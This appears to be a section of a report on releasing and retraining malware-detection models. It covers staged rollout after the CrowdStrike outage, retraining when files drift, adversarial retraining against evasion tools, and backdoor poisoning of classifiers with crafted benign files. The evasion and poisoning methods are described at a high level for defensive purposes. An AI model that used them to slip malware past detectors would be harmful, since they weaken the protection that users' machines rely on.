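| Nothing compared the number of fields with the number of values | The software that builds the sensor now checks this, from 27 July |
| The sensor could read past the end of the list | A check on the sensor prevents it, from 25 July |
| Tests used only wildcards | Tests now try a specific value in every field |
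| CrowdStrike tested only the first rule of each type | It now tests every new rule |
| New rules went to all customers together | New rules go to a small trial group, then to successively larger ones, with a wait at each stage |
| Customers could not delay this content | Customers can choose when and where to install it |

Staged release matters most because it also limits the harm from bugs that nobody anticipated. If CrowdStrike had first released its faulty update to 1% of the affected machines and stopped there, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million.

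A learned model could fail in the same way, because a model file is data and the code that reads it is written for a certain number of features. EMBER's feature list grew from 2,381 numbers in the previous version to 2,568 in the 2024 edition, so a product that paired the new model with the old feature extractor would have a mismatch much like CrowdStrike's. Shipping the model and the code in one release, as CrowdStrike did, makes this less likely.

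A false positive can disable a machine without crashing the kernel. In April 2010, an update to McAfee's antivirus software mistook svchost.exe, a core Windows component, for malware on computers running Windows XP. Many of them restarted repeatedly or lost their network connections. David Weston, who led Microsoft's response to the CrowdStrike outage, says in CRN's *Microsoft OS Security Exec Is Working With Competitors To Improve Deployment Practices* that a bad signature that deletes a system file from user mode leaves customers in much the same position as a kernel crash. He says a staged release limits the harm in either case.

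### Release rules for security vendors

Microsoft used its position as the maker of Windows to spread staged release to other vendors. The Microsoft Virus Initiative gives member companies technical help and closer access to Windows, and it already required them to hold a yearly certificate from an independent testing laboratory. Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025) announced that version 3.0 of the program also requires gradual updates, deployment rings, monitoring and tested incident response plans.

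About a year after the outage, Weston said that dozens of vendors met the requirements and others were still working on them. CrowdStrike says it has met all the requirements. Splashtop (2026), a maker of remote-access software, announced on 18 November 2026 that it had joined the program and said that its updates follow safe deployment practices.

The announcement sets no minimum waiting time and no size for the first ring, so two vendors could both comply and still expose very different numbers of customers to a faulty file. Most of the public evidence of compliance comes from the vendors themselves. WatchGuard's compliance document lists acceptance criteria for stability, startup time and compatibility with Windows, but none for false positives. Microsoft and Arctic Wolf say they watch for false positives during a rollout.

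Microsoft has also been building a platform that lets security products work outside the kernel. It announced in *What's next* on 17 November 2026 that the platform was generally available on Windows 11. Products can use it from user mode to monitor files, processes and the registry, and to block what they find. Sophos and Bitdefender planned their first products on the platform for the end of 2026, and CrowdStrike planned its first for the first quarter of 2027. Microsoft planned a preview of Defender for the same quarter. Vendors don't have to use the platform, and CrowdStrike describes it as an addition to its kernel-level protection, so staged release is still needed for now to limit the damage from faults in the kernel.

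### How often to retrain

If frequent releases carry risks, a vendor needs to know how much accuracy they add. A model that is never retrained loses a lot of accuracy over several years, as the tree-based models in EXE-Bench did. *TESSERACT* (2024) followed a model on the original EMBER files over 21 months. The model's F1 score fell after January 2018 and then settled at a lower level, and it averaged 0.80 over the whole period. Adjusting the share of malware in the training data raised the average to 0.83 without any newer files. Some of the drop may not be due to drift, because EMBER's creators deliberately chose harder malware for 2018.

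The loss is much smaller over weeks. The EMBER2024 test files are one to 12 weeks newer than the training files. The model did well on them, and Joyce and colleagues conclude that their features resist drift over such short periods and that the model copes well with new versions of known families. It did worse on families missing from the training data, so frequent retraining is most useful just after a new family appears, provided that labeled examples of it exist.

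A vendor can also retrain only when the files have changed. *Cluster Analysis and Concept Drift Detection in Malware* (2025) sorts successive batches of files into clusters and calculates for each file

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is the file's average distance to the others in its own cluster and b is its average distance to those in the nearest other cluster. A value near 1 means that the file fits its cluster well. If the average of s changes from one batch to the next, the method assumes drift and retrains the model. Retraining at every interval was on average much more accurate than never retraining, and retraining only after a drift signal was about as good.

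*Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) compared the same options in 400 experiments, 240 of which used one of three drift detectors. Retraining on a drift signal was far more accurate than never retraining and slightly less accurate than retraining on a fixed schedule.

Both studies measure accuracy, which is a poor guide to detection at the very low false positive rates that products need. Their results still suggest that a vendor could skip some endpoint model updates with little loss, and each skipped update would avoid another check for false alarms and another staged release. The vendor has less reason to skip updates on its servers, where a new model is easier to withdraw. Drift signals may also miss deliberate evasion, since malware altered to resemble benign software might hardly change the clusters.

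### Whether retraining closes more than the known trick

When a vendor finds malware that evades its model, the obvious response is to add those files to the training data. *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models* (Jurečková, Jureček and colleagues, 2026) tests how much this helps. The researchers trained random forests on EMBER features for three malware families, with 250 malicious and 250 benign files for each, then used an automated tool to alter the malware until it evaded the model. In one version of the experiment, they retrained the model once on the altered files. In another, they repeated the attack and retraining until the tool found almost nothing new.

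The table shows the share of test malware that the tool got past each model.

| Family | No retraining | One round | Repeated rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mokes | 95.83% | 6.25% | 0% (4 rounds) |
| Strab | 77.36% | 45.28% | 1.89% (5 rounds) |
| DCRat | 96.00% | 90.00% | 0% (3 rounds) |

One round of retraining nearly solved the problem for Mokes but did almost nothing for DCRat. A vendor that retrains once and then tests only the malware it already knows could easily miss this difference. Progress was also uneven when retraining was repeated. Against Strab, the tool produced 128 new evasive files in the first round, 118 in the second, 25 in the third, 99 in the fourth and one in the fifth.

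The percentages are based on only about 50 malicious test files per family. There were also too few benign files to show whether retraining had raised false alarms beyond what a product could accept. Most importantly, the same tool produced the training and test files, so the final column shows how well the model resists that tool but gives little evidence of how well it resists other methods.

A test may also find no new evasive files because the simulated attacker had too little training. *REPLICANT* (2026) trains an automated attacker and a detector against each other for 15 rounds. With a fixed amount of attacker training per round, the number of new evasive files collapsed after five rounds. When the researchers doubled that amount every five rounds, the attacker kept finding new files through all 15. A vendor that stops when its own testing tool finds no more evasive files therefore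 can't conclude that a more persistent attacker would find none.

*Mal-D2GAN* (2025) tests what happens when an attacker adapts to an updated detector. After retraining, a random forest detected every known altered example from each of three generators, neural networks that learn to produce evasive examples. The generators then trained against the updated forest.

| Generator | Detected after the forest retrained | Detected after the generator also retrained |
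|---|---|---|
| Mal-D2GAN | 100% | 0.29% |
| MalGAN | 100% | 16.96% |
| Mal-LSGAN | 100% | 100% |

The fix worked against one generator but failed almost completely against another. Generators of this type usually alter lists of features rather than working programs, so real attackers would probably find it harder to recover from the fix. But the order of events is realistic for an endpoint model, because attackers receive the new model when customers do.

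Lucas and colleagues trained byte-reading networks on three kinds of alteration, which helped only partly against kinds not used in training. Herzog and colleagues found in Android tests that monthly retraining protected an unconstrained detector only when the new training data included altered apps.

A fast fix therefore reliably blocks the known trick, but how well it blocks related tricks varies widely. It can also make the next evasion harder. Jurečková and colleagues found that against Strab, the average successful attack needed 31 queries before retraining and 3,118 afterwards. How much that increase hinders an attacker depends on where the model runs. Yang and colleagues needed about 0.03 seconds per query for the products they copied, and at that speed 3,118 queries take about a minute and a half. If each query had to wait eight seconds for an emulator, they would take almost seven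 hours. If each had to go to the vendor's servers, the vendor would have 3,118 chances to notice the attack.

Changing a model's features or structure blocks more evasion techniques than retraining it on new examples. Dropping a fragile feature stops every technique that depends on it, and a monotonic constraint stops every technique that only adds to the features. Both changes take longer to prepare and check than another round of training. A vendor can sensibly block the known files by signature within hours, retrain within days, and then use the time gained to change the features.

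### Attackers who feed the training data

The faster new files enter the training data, the less time a vendor has to examine them. Files can be mislabeled even when no one is trying to influence the model. *Trident* cites a study that found malware developers often submitted early versions of a program to public services such as VirusTotal and changed it until no product detected it. If a vendor trains immediately on the verdicts from such a service, the finished malware enters the training data as a benign file.

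Attackers can also do this deliberately, which is called poisoning. In one attempt that Microsoft caught, attackers sent fake traffic to build a good reputation for a certificate. *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi, Meyer and colleagues, 2021) describes a subtler form in which the attacker doesn't need to control the labels. The attacker submits harmless programs that share an unusual combination of feature values. The vendor correctly labels them benign, and the model may learn that the combination is a sign of benign software. Malware with the same combination can then get through. The attacks worked on models for Windows programs, PDF documents and Android apps, and the defenses the researchers tried could not fully stop them when the poisoned files resembled ordinary ones.

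Waiting 90 days for better labels helps against malware that products miss at first, but not against this second kind of poisoning, because the labels are already right.

The release process is unlikely to catch a poisoned model. The model behaves normally on ordinary files, so it passes the check against benign software, causes no crashes and raises no extra alarms in the early rings. The vendor has to guard against poisoning before training, for example by limiting how many files one source can contribute or by examining large groups of new benign files that share rare properties. Comparing each new model with an older one on the same malware may also help, but only if some of that malware has the attacker's combination of properties.

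A monotonic model resists the form of the attack that relies on added content, because it can't learn to lower a score when a feature value rises. Poisoned benign files can still weaken it if they contain features that malware needs. Training will then give those features less weight, and some malware that the model used to detect may score below the threshold.
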